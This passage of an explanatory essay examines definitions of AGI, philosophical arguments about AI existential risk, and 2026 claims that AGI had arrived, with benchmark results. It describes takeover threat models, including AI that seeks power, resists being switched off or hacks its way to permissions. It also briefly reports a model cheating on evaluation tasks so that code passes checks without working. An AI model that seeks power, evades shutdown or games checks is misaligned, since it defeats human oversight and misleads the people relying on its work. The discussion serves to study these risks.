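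Hassabis's motives also complicate the comparison, because he acknowledged using urgent language partly to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously. He may believe every date he has given, but a forecaster who wants to use the change as evidence would need to know what he would have said in private and which abilities he would have meant.

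## Which definition the arguments about risk need

Many people want a date for AGI because they think it might be dangerous. Beckstead gave a 15% chance that, if somebody develops AGI by 2070, humanity will lose control of it and go extinct or lose much of its potential. To defend or attack such a number, people need an argument about what the machines could do and what they would aim for. The best-known argument is about "intelligence", and two philosophers think it works only because the word changes meaning halfway through.

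### Two senses of "intelligence" in one argument

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the argument for existential risk made by writers such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom. One premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and people could not control it. The other is the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake (Bostrom, 2012, *The Superintelligent Will*). In the standard example, an AI whose only final goal is to make paperclips becomes superintelligent and turns the whole Earth, including the people on it, into paperclips.

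Müller and Cannon accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" has a different sense in each.

| Step | Claim | Sense that makes it plausible |
|---|---|---|
| Premise 1 | Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people could not control it | General: better than people at nearly every kind of thinking |
| Premise 2 | Any level of intelligence can go with any goal | Instrumental: good at finding ways to reach a given goal |
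| Conclusion | Superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity | Needs one sense that fits both premises |

An argument proves nothing if a key word changes meaning partway through. For example, feathers are light (in weight), and what is light (in color) cannot be dark, but it doesn't follow that there are no dark feathers.

Müller and Cannon try to repair the argument by using "intelligence" in the same sense in both premises. They doubt that the orthogonality thesis holds if that sense is general intelligence, because people can think about their goals and change them, sometimes for ethical reasons. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could decide that this was a waste of a life, and an intellect far beyond ours should be able to do the same.

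Müller and Cannon doubt that the machine would be dangerous if "intelligence" is instrumental in both premises. Programs already play Go better than anyone, and nobody fears them, because they know nothing beyond the board. A Go program becomes a threat only if it realises that it can't win if somebody switches it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who must keep deciding which battles are worth fighting. A program that can step back from the board to consider bribery is thinking more like the general. They see no reason why it would stop at bribery and not also consider that a promise is worth keeping or that some things matter more than Go.

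They conclude that nobody has yet given a sound argument that superintelligent AI threatens humanity's existence. But they accept that a highly capable machine with only instrumental intelligence could do very significant, perhaps catastrophic, damage if people designed or used it badly. That risk would still concern a foundation that wants to prevent catastrophes.

### Whether skill at reaching goals is enough

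In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligent machine could think about ethics, but denies that this would make it change its goals.

Suppose the paperclip AI considers whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. Its only standard for comparing goals is the number of paperclips, and switching would usually mean fewer of them, so it keeps its old goal. It could understand that killing everyone breaks the Ten Commandments without giving that any weight. The Go program can likewise consider whether killing everyone has "negative utility", but if utility means games won, it will conclude that the answer is no.

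Häggström describes one kind of exception, in which a stronger AI captures the paperclip maker and threatens to destroy it and every paperclip in reach. The stronger AI offers instead to build and maintain a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the paperclip maker changes its goal to preserving ecosystems. The paperclip maker agrees because this produces more paperclips.

His reply explains why a machine might search beyond the Go board for better ways to win while keeping winning as its goal. It also fits Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, which requires success in a wide range of environments. A program that can only play Go has little intelligence of that kind, so its harmlessness is weak evidence that machines with much more of it would be harmless.

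Müller and Cannon can still point out that people revise their goals, but they also note that people often do so when one goal conflicts with another. A father who gives up a promotion to see more of his children, for example, already cared about them. A machine with a single final goal would have no other final goal to weigh against it. A definition of intelligence can't settle whether real machines will have a single final goal, because that depends on how developers build and train them.

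Häggström admits that part of his case is circular. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why the AI couldn't recognise that some other goal was worthier, and he answered that an AI which did so had never really had paperclips as its final goal. This assumes that an AI can have a fixed final goal of that kind. That might be impossible if three contested philosophical claims are all true: that there are objective moral facts, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and that whoever learns them will act on them.

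He is sceptical, but thinks this possibility should lower the estimated risk without removing it. For example, suppose the risk is 10% if at least one of the three claims is false, and zero if all are true. Someone who gives a 30% chance to all three being true should put the risk at 0.7 × 10% = 7%. Zero may be too low even if all three are true, since the moral facts might not favour human survival. Bostrom once considered whether the true morality might be to maximise pleasure, in which case a machine that acted on it might replace us with matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible.

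Arguments about AI risk can shift between claims as well as between definitions of "intelligence". *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses people who use the orthogonality thesis of defending the modest claim that a brilliant machine with terrible goals is possible in theory, and then relying on a stronger one. The possibility alone is a poor reason to expect such a machine. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip story highly unrealistic because it assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and values. If the two develop together in practice, as they did in animals, the theoretical possibility may not matter much.

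The argument also needs a reason why machines with so many possible goals would be dangerous to us. The usual reason is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals will pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as gaining resources and surviving. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) finds that fears of superintelligence often rest on this claim together with the orthogonality thesis. Müller and Cannon's two premises do not include instrumental convergence.

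Philosophers disagree about instrumental convergence too. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) mentions two recent sceptics. J. Dmitri Gallow accepts that some instrumental goals are convergent but doubts that power is one of them, and David Thorstad thinks the formal arguments fail to support worries about catastrophe. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that none of the leading defences of instrumental convergence establishes a version strong enough for the argument about risk. These objections are to the argument's claims about what machines would do, and would remain even if everyone agreed on what "intelligence" means.

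### Cognitive ability and the power to get things done

Another short argument for concern compares us with other animals. People control the fate of chimpanzees because people are more intelligent, so machines that are more intelligent than people will control ours. The writer Magnus Vinding (2017), in *Response to a Conversation on “Intelligence”*, objects that "intelligence" can mean cognitive abilities or the ability to achieve goals, and that people slide from one to the other. The argument then goes:

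1. Machines will surpass people in *cognitive abilities*.
2. People dominate other animals because of their superior *ability to achieve goals*.
3. So machines will dominate people.

The meaning shifts between the first two lines. Cognitive abilities are only part of what lets people achieve goals. Vinding writes that a competent head on a body without arms or legs could not escape from a lion. People also have hands, voices, and a culture that has accumulated tools over thousands of years. Vinding thinks the size of the world economy is a better guide than a person's IQ to how many of their goals they can achieve. He argues in *When Machines Improve Machines* that asking whether machine intelligence could "explode" then amounts to asking whether the whole economy could, and he considers recent growth trends a reason for doubt.

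In *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (2020), Vinding adds that our lead over chimpanzees came from acquiring symbolic language, which a species can do only once. Machines may use language much better than we do, but we will still be using it too.

Unlike the head without a body, an AI starts out able to learn from what people have written, run software and send instructions to anyone with an email address. One of the people Vinding was answering thought that technology makes a quick takeover more likely, because better tools multiply any advantage in intelligence. Vinding replied that everyone else has the better tools too, and that an AI would have more to master before it could overtake them.

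The comparison with chimpanzees can't settle which of these views is right. Joseph Carlsmith, who takes the danger seriously, concedes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. Vinding's distinction doesn't show that clever machines are safe, but it does mean that anyone who claims they are dangerous has to say what they would have access to, such as the bank account a machine would need to carry out a fraud it had devised.

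### Three properties in place of the word

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for Open Philanthropy, makes the case for concern almost without the word. He briefly uses "intelligence" as a label for abilities such as planning, learning and communicating, and adds that "very little will rest on the term". His argument is about systems with three properties:

- **Advanced capability:** the system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy.
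- **Agentic planning:** it makes plans and carries them out, in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- **Strategic awareness:** that model is good enough to represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people and the real world.

AlphaGo, the Go program, plans in this sense because it uses a model of the game to choose its moves. It has no strategic awareness, since its model covers only the game. When a language model writes an excellent business plan on request, that doesn't count as planning, because the model didn't choose the plan to promote an objective of its own. A strategically aware system could predict about as well as a person what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop people from turning it off, and would use those predictions in its plans.

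Carlsmith then gives six claims about the period to 2070, each of which assumes the ones before it:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build systems with all three properties.
2. People have strong incentives to build and use them.
3. It is much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that look attractive enough to use.
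4. Some of the systems in use do seek power in such ways, and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage.
5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

None of these claims depends on a machine being intelligent in general. The dispute between Müller, Cannon and Häggström bears on the third claim, about how hard it is to give machines the right objectives. That claim would be false if very capable machines tended to reason their way to decent goals. Vinding's objection is also relevant, because Carlsmith defines capability by the power that performing a task gives in today's world.

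In April 2021, Carlsmith put the probability of all six claims being true at about 5%, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. He gave the first claim a probability of about 65%. He says the danger doesn't require AGI, superintelligence or human-level AI, although he expects much of his discussion to apply to them.

Carlsmith's terms are still vague. "Some set of tasks" could mean hacking alone, or hacking, persuasion and military strategy together. "Significant power" depends on what everyone else can do, because superb hacking brings less power when defences are also superb. Carlsmith was unsure whether AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft, does anything close enough to planning. He lists such unclear concepts among the most likely ways for these arguments to mislead, and says he has yet to hear of a good threshold that is both necessary and sufficient for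 danger. He set his own threshold low, so it includes some systems that might not be very threatening.

Howard's clairvoyant would therefore have to ask what the first claim means. The fourth is clearer because it specifies a trillion dollars of damage, but she would still have to ask how to tell whether the damage came from the systems' objectives or from an ordinary malfunction. The vagueness matters less for the final probability than for the first claim alone, because people could recognize that nearly all of humanity had lost power to machines without deciding whether the machines were good enough at persuasion.

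### How a definition can change the 15%

Beckstead's 15% is a conditional probability, the chance of catastrophe *given* AGI by 2070. Call the catastrophe *C* and the arrival of AGI *A*. By definition,

*P*(*C* given *A*) = *P*(*C* and *A*) ÷ *P*(*A*)

The fund's definition automatically counts AI that causes such a catastrophe as AGI, so *C* never happens without *A*, and the formula becomes

*P*(*C* given *A*) = *P*(*C*) ÷ *P*(*A*)

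A forecaster's view of how the world will go fixes *P*(*C*), the total risk. The rest of the definition affects only *P*(*A*). Suppose the total risk by 2070 is 6% and three people with the same expectations about the world define AGI differently:

| Definition of AGI | Chance of AGI by 2070 | Chance of catastrophe given AGI | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 17% | 35.3% | 6% |
| Moderate | 40% | 15% | 6% |
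| Loose | 90% | 6.7% | 6% |

The moderate row is close to Beckstead's own position. The trapezoid he described gives about a 42% chance of AGI by 2070, and 15% of that is a little over 6%. The loose definition adds many futures in which AI is impressive enough to count as AGI but no catastrophe follows. This lowers the conditional figure to 6.7%, below the fund's 7% threshold for a $500,000 prize. The strict definition raises it above 35%, the threshold for a prize in the other direction. An entrant could in principle have reached either threshold by persuading Beckstead to define "AGI" differently, without changing his mind about what will happen.

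Changing the definition of AGI could not have won the $1.5 million for getting the conditional figure below 3%, because that figure would still be 6% even if AGI were certain to arrive.

The first of this calculation's two assumptions is that every definition includes the automatic rule. Without it, the AI in some catastrophic futures might never meet the strict definition, perhaps because it couldn't do manual work. If those futures account for 2 of the 6 percentage points of total risk, the chance of AGI falls from 17% to 15%, and the chance of AGI followed by catastrophe is 4%. The chance of catastrophe given AGI is then 4 ÷ 15 = 26.7%. Multiplying that by the chance of AGI gives 4%, which leaves out a third of the total risk.

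The other assumption is that the catastrophe also happens by 2070. The fund set that deadline for AGI but not for the catastrophe. Under a looser definition, AGI arrives earlier, so the estimate can include catastrophes after 2070 that a moderate definition would leave out. If those catastrophes added one percentage point, the figure for the loose definition would be 7 ÷ 90 = 7.8%, and there would be no prize.

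Comparing Carlsmith's 5% directly with Beckstead's 15% also exaggerates their disagreement, because the 5% is a total probability and the 15% is conditional on the first claim. Dividing 5% by the 65% Carlsmith gave the first claim yields a conditional probability of 7.7%, about half of Beckstead's. If Carlsmith still held the 65% in 2022, his later total of over 10% implies a conditional probability above 15%. Beckstead had called Carlsmith's estimates reasonable, though perhaps somewhat low overall.

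A fund deciding how much to spend on preventing catastrophe should look mainly at the total risk. The conditional figure shows how alarmed someone should be if they learned only that AGI had arrived. Under the loose definition, that news would raise the risk from 6% to 6.7%, which is little reason to change plans, but under the strict one it would raise the risk almost sixfold.

### Acting on abilities instead of on AGI

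A law that requires safety tests for "AGI" has no effect until the regulator and the courts agree that some system qualifies, and AI systems can behave harmfully before then. For instance, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of METR's tasks in June 2026. A bank that let such a model write its payment software unsupervised might get code that passed every check but didn't work. The bank would want to know how often the model cheats, and it could find that out without settling whether the model is AGI.

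Even a crude system can be dangerous if people give it enough power. A commenter on the forum post *Don't expect AGI anytime soon* observed that the meaning of AGI has little to do with when AI will be able to destroy us, since somebody would only have to connect an existing program to a nuclear arsenal and let it decide. Carlsmith's argument wouldn't cover that case, because the program wouldn't need to plan or seek power.

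Arguing about definitions can still be useful if it makes people say which abilities they fear, since the word "AGI" leaves that unclear. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* quotes Bostrom's 2014 claim that some profound issues arise only with machines general enough to substitute for humans across the board. Carlsmith thinks that a few powerful abilities, combined with planning, could be enough. A government that agrees with Bostrom can wait for signs of broad ability, while one that agrees with Carlsmith should already be testing AI systems for hacking and persuasion.

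Vagueness about a danger can also be convenient for people who invoke it. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that venture capitalists who claim to be protecting humanity's future can present extreme risk-taking as an ethical duty. This would be harder if they had to name the ability they feared and explain how their companies would make it safer.

In *AGI is not a milestone* (AI Snake Oil, May 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against treating AGI as an event to prepare for. They think a company's announcement that it had built AGI, by whatever definition, should change nothing for businesses, governments or safety. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which undeniably worked and affected the world at once. They argue that AGI has no threshold that everyone would notice, and they expect its economic effects to take decades because firms have to find uses for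 it, retrain people and reorganise.

They think people want to know about AGI because of its effects but need a definition based on the system itself, and that a system's properties are only loosely connected to its effects. OpenAI's 2018 definition requires systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Whether an AI outperforms medical researchers depends partly on whether anyone lets it run experiments on patients, which no laboratory test can show. Under this definition, observers could therefore recognize a system as AGI only in retrospect.

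Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about danger by distinguishing *capability*, which is what a system can do when someone gives it a task, from *power*, which is its ability to change its surroundings. Proving theorems is a capability, while permission to order materials and direct experiments is power that people decide whether to grant. They conclude that people can stay in control of AI at any level of capability. They expect companies to have good business reasons to oversee the AI they deploy, and want regulation to strengthen those reasons where necessary.

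Carlsmith's report, written four years earlier, gives the most direct answer. It argues that a system that plans and has strategic awareness may seek more power than people grant it, because more power would help it reach its objectives. He contrasts this with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. If he is right, a machine's power depends partly on its capabilities after all, since a machine that is good enough at hacking can obtain permissions that nobody gave it.

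The disagreement is about whether people can keep a capable planner within the limits they set, and it has little to do with the word "AGI". The philosophers who doubt that machines will seek power by default strengthen Narayanan and Kapoor's case. But Narayanan and Kapoor assume that companies and governments will keep making careful choices while they compete with one another, and a single careless choice might be enough to let a planner escape its limits.

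Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that an announcement of AGI would be useless under *any* definition also seems too strong. A threshold can be useful without marking a natural boundary, as the voting age is. If a company announced that its system had met Carlsmith's three conditions, a regulator would have good reason to inspect it right away. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want early warning of AI that can keep improving itself. They point out that definitions of AGI don't capture this ability, because either could arrive while the other was still far away.

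## Judging whether AGI has arrived

Narayanan and Kapoor thought a company's announcement of AGI should change nothing. But until April 2026, part of the partnership between OpenAI and Microsoft depended on the term "AGI", so an announcement by OpenAI could have had large consequences for Microsoft.

### The Microsoft and OpenAI agreement

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, it became the preferred partner for selling what OpenAI called its "pre-AGI technologies". Microsoft's commercial rights would end if OpenAI achieved AGI, so the companies needed a way to tell when that had happened. OpenAI's April 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Willison (2026) points out in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that a contract needs a more concrete definition.

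The charter requires a system to be good at many kinds of work and to do that work without a person directing every step, as Business Standard notes. But "most" work could mean most occupations, most working hours or most of what employers pay in wages. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, says in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that what counts as economically valuable depends on labour markets, regulation and what societies choose to reward. For example, if AI made translation almost free, translation might no longer count as valuable work, and excelling at it would bring a machine no closer to meeting the definition.

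In 2023, the companies seem to have chosen something easier to measure. According to documents that The Information, a technology news site, described in December 2024, AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

An accountant could apply this definition more easily than the charter's, although Howard's clairvoyant would still ask whether OpenAI must actually earn the money or only be able to. A larger problem is that profit is a poor measure of intelligence. A rather limited program could earn $100 billion if enough people subscribed, and OpenAI would earn nothing from a brilliant program if it gave it away.

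In October 2025 the companies handed the decision to other people. OpenAI (2025) announced that if it declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. Several terms depended on AGI:

- The revenue-sharing agreement would last until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until the end of 2030, whichever came first.
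- Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, would keep its exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to software developers until AGI.

OpenAI therefore had a financial reason to declare AGI, and Microsoft to dispute it, so an outside panel made sense. But the companies didn't announce who would sit on the panel or what definition it would apply. In February 2026 they said only that the contractual definition remained the same, so the public couldn't tell whether the experts would judge a machine's abilities or its profits.

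The panel's role ended on 27 April 2026, when Microsoft (2026) and OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement. OpenAI will share revenue with Microsoft through 2030, up to a fixed total and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps a licence, now non-exclusive, to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. Microsoft's announcement does not mention AGI, and Willison concluded that the clause no longer applied. The Brazilian magazine Exame (2026) reports that there is now no panel and that OpenAI has no duty to say whether it has reached AGI.

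The removal of the AGI condition is weak evidence either that AGI was about to arrive or that the idea was empty. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, which cites The Information, the immediate reason for the negotiations was that OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon, which Microsoft feared would breach their contract. Both companies were willing to replace the condition with dates and a cap on payments, but most firms would prefer those terms to a vague condition with billions of dollars at stake, whatever they believed about the technology.

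The episode also shows the risk of tying a forecast to a particular panel. Anyone who had forecast that "the panel will verify AGI by 2030" would have lost the panel within six months, for reasons unrelated to what machines could do.

### Claims of arrival from 2023 to 2026

Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig of Stanford University announced in a 2023 essay that AGI had arrived. Musser reports that they based this on language models' ability to do things they weren't directly trained to do. Agüera y Arcas treats generality and skill as separate dimensions, so a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were general but barely articulate. This definition is usable and has a low threshold. If a forecaster had adopted it in September 2022 and given AGI a 20% chance by 2043, the forecast would have resolved about a year later.

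A group of academics claimed in February 2026 that AI had reached human level. Briggs, in *Why The Recent Claims Of AGI Fail*, quotes the philosopher Edward Feser, who replied that the academics had no serious definition of intelligence and were in effect appealing to the Turing test. Feser thinks the test can't distinguish real intelligence from a clever simulation of it, an objection much like Block's.

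Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has twice claimed that AGI has been achieved. In March 2026 he made the claim to the podcaster Lex Fridman, defining AGI as the ability to create a billion-dollar company (Fortune, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, 2026). On 6 September he wrote on X that "AGI has arrived" and credited OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, but gave no definition. This second claim was unproven by his earlier standard. The analyst Gil Luria told Fortune (2026) that Astra might in theory be able to build such a company, but that this was "a hypothetical" until somebody had seen it happen.

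Huang also had a commercial interest. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that in the same post he promised 400,000 more of the chips that run such models. OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution that day.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had been more careful when the company released Astra on 3 September. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he said that people might eventually look back on the model as the arrival of AGI and that he believed OpenAI had reached it, but he left users to decide. OpenAI made no formal claim in its launch materials, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term". Under the agreement of October 2025, a formal declaration would have gone to the expert panel, but by September there was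 no panel to receive one.

*AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the research firm Forrester, dismisses Huang's claim as closer to marketing than measurement. Yet Forrester's analysts argue for a similar conclusion on their own criteria, because Astra learns, collaborates and builds tools. They admit that its learning lasts only for a session, that its collaboration is unreliable and that it needs close supervision. A system that needs close supervision may fit Forrester's definition of AGI, but it can hardly be the "highly autonomous" system in OpenAI's charter.

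The boldest claim came from Elon Musk, whose companies also develop AI. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Two days later Musk wrote, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity", according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI*. The singularity is a hypothetical period in which AI far surpasses people and technology advances very quickly. Musk's post named no model and gave no evidence.

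LeCun replied that cars still can't drive themselves everywhere, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. He added that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without training, and called this "a rather strange kind of superintelligence," as quoted in NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'*. Another user objected that the 17-year-old already had 17 years of training. The objection is fair, because Chollet's measure also accounts for what a learner knew beforehand.

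Inc. Russia reports that Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had finished independent technical checks of the proof by 27 November, and that it passed the main ones. The institute that offers a million-dollar prize for a proof hadn't yet recognised it. Even if Musk and LeCun agreed that the proof is correct, they could still disagree about superintelligence, because Musk is judging AI by its greatest achievement and LeCun by its worst failures.

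When a claim comes without a definition, a critic can only test it against definitions from elsewhere. Marcus did this in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, written in July 2026 after remarks by Altman and Musk. He tested the claim against several meanings of "singularity", including technology that grows beyond human control and people merging with machines, and concluded that none of them matched the state of the world.

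### Comparing Astra with the proposed tests

The AGI Society, a research association with its own conference and journal, took the same approach to Huang's and Brockman's claims. In *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI*, published on 10 September 2026, the society notes that neither man gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. It collected the tests that researchers had proposed and looked for Astra's results on them.

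Astra has direct results on many recent tests. Apart from the ARC games, the society lists these, mostly as OpenAI reported them:

| Test | Astra's score |
|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics) | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 (operating a computer) | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam (office tasks) | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (working by typed commands) | 57.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools (expert questions) | 57.2% |
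| AutomationBench (workflows with several steps) | 41.4% |

These scores show broad ability, but they don't show whether Astra meets the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter. To know whether it "outperforms humans" at workflows, we would need to know how often office workers complete the same ones. Astra's score of 41.4% would beat workers who complete 30% of them, but would fall far short of workers who complete 95%.

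For some of the older tests, including Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the only evidence comes from earlier GPT models. In the Lovelace Test, a machine must create something that its designers can't explain from the way they built it. A newer model may not be able to do everything its predecessors did, because developers sometimes improve one ability at the expense of another. By early December OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, judged more intelligent but less useful in many ways. Success in the imitation game also depends heavily on the instructions a model receives, as GPT-4.5's results with and without its persona showed.

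A result can also come from a more capable system than the one being judged. Within days of the claims about Astra, OpenAI published a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe how fluids flow. A more powerful internal model had produced the proof, and Astra helped put it into a form a computer could check. The society therefore treats the proof as evidence of what OpenAI can build and warns against crediting it to Astra.

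The society found no direct evaluation of Astra for other proposed abilities. Some tests on the society's list require much more than text. In the coffee test, often attributed to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a machine must enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee (Scientific American, *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*). Astra is a program, so it can't attempt this unless somebody connects it to a robot. Whether that counts against it depends on whether "general" includes physical work. Hendrycks and colleagues disagreed about this with those who give half the marks to sensorimotor abilities.

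The society concluded that the published evidence doesn't yet establish that Astra is AGI, according to Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?*. Astra could still be AGI, because it may have abilities that nobody has tested. A scientist can leave that question open, but a forecast that must be scored on a fixed date needs an answer. If the scoring rule treats the lack of a published result as a "no", an untested ability counts as a failure. Metaculus's rules instead keep the question open, and a later test could show that the system had qualified from the start.

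### Two scores on ARC-AGI-3

Brockman pointed to ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar games on which Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of the games.

A "harness" is the software that connects a model to a test, and ARC Prize used two. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. With the Provider Adapter harness, the model also keeps its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the record of a long game so that the record remains usable. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores at six settings for how much reasoning the model does.

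| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness matters much more than the effort setting. Astra did far better with the adapter at its lowest effort setting than without the adapter at its highest. This suggests that its main difficulty in the Standard harness was keeping track of what it had already worked out. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the complaint that rival developers can't use the adapter.

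ARC Prize also compared Astra with about 500 members of the public. With the adapter, Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of the levels. This result refuted ARC Prize's prediction, made before the test's launch, that people would keep learning such games in fewer moves than machines.

ARC Prize nevertheless denies that Astra's result proves Astra is AGI, and said when it launched the test that even a near-perfect score would not be proof. It defines AGI, much as Chollet does, as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently. The games cover a small range of skills, and each has fixed rules and a definite goal. In a new job, by contrast, a person may have to work out the goal while colleagues disagree about it and the market changes. The count of moves also leaves out everything Astra learned in training, which was Bach's complaint about language models.

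A test can be necessary for AGI without being sufficient. Suppose a judge gives a 20% chance that a new system is AGI. The judge thinks that any AGI would solve the games, but that 40% of advanced systems that aren't AGI would solve them too. If the system succeeds, the probability rises to

0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 38%

If a system fails a test that any AGI would pass, the probability that it is AGI falls to zero. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness. If ARC Prize is right, Astra's 62.7% is evidence against the claim that AGI has arrived, while the 99.9% can make the claim more likely but can't prove it.

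Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that there will probably never be a single test for AGI, because of the word "general". He was confident that Astra would fail at trivial things that an eight-year-old can do. But ruling out AGI over one such failure would be harsh, since many intelligent adults can't do some things that children can.

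### Eight tasks out of ten

At the end of 2024, Marcus agreed on a test with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and is much more optimistic about AI. They bet on whether AI systems would be able to do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The easier tasks include following the plot of an unfamiliar film and learning a new video game within hours. The harder ones include writing books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize and making discoveries worthy of a Nobel. If AI systems meet the target, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If they don't, Brundage will give $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. A panel of judges will decide.

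Brundage breaks even if the probability *p* of eight or more successes satisfies 2,000 × *p* = 20,000 × (1 − *p*), which gives *p* = 91%. Anyone who took his side purely for the expected money would have to believe that eight or more successes were at least 91% likely. A forecast of 91% will have a Brier score of 0.83 if there are fewer than eight. The stakes are weaker evidence of what Marcus believes, because the bet favours him at any probability below 91%.

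The bet has a deadline and named tasks, and the rule of eight prevents a single hard task from deciding the outcome. But its terms refer to "AI systems" in the plural, so one system could write the film summaries and another make the discoveries. Brundage could therefore win even if no single system were general, whereas Metaculus's questions require a single general system.

When Astra appeared in September 2026, Marcus wrote that no AI had yet succeeded at any of the ten tasks, as far as he knew. The Physics Forums thread *On Progress Toward AGI* reproduces his remarks. This is one bettor's opinion, and the judges have until the end of 2027 to rule. It may soon be out of date, because one of the tasks is to turn mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check, and AI has made rapid progress at that.

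Marcus has put his name to two standards of very different difficulty, the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues and the ten tasks in his bet. After Huang's post, he chose to discuss the tasks, which are harder. Forrester's analysts accuse him of moving the goalposts. They say he helped write the definition and then moved on to the tasks, some of which they think look more like superintelligence. But the bet came first, almost a year before the definition.

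Of the definitions in this table, only the first gives a clear "yes":

| Definition | Evidence in late 2026 | Has AGI arrived? |
|---|---|---|
| Does things it wasn't directly trained to do (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig) | Language models could in 2023 | Yes |
| Can create a billion-dollar company (Huang in March) | Nobody has shown that it can | Not shown |
| Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work (OpenAI) | Mixed scores on office tasks | Not shown |
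| Acquires any skill a human can, as efficiently (ARC Prize) | Excellent at one kind of game, with the adapter | Not shown |
| Eight of ten tasks (Marcus and Brundage) | None by September, as far as Marcus knew | Not yet |
| Transforms the world as much as cheap replacements for all workers would (Beckstead) | People still do most of the world's work | No |

So Astra didn't settle the Future Fund's 20% forecast, regardless of what Brockman and Huang called it. The fund had asked about a transformation of the world, which had clearly not happened by the end of 2026.

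### "Jagged AGI"

In November 2026, Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, asked on his blog, One Useful Thing, whether Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5.2, was AGI. He defined AGI as AI that matches most human experts at most of the intellectual work a person can do on a computer. He noted that this definition leaves out the physical world, dealing with people, and most actual jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many. He answered "almost" and called the model "jagged AGI" because it matches experts at some parts of a task and falls well behind them at others.

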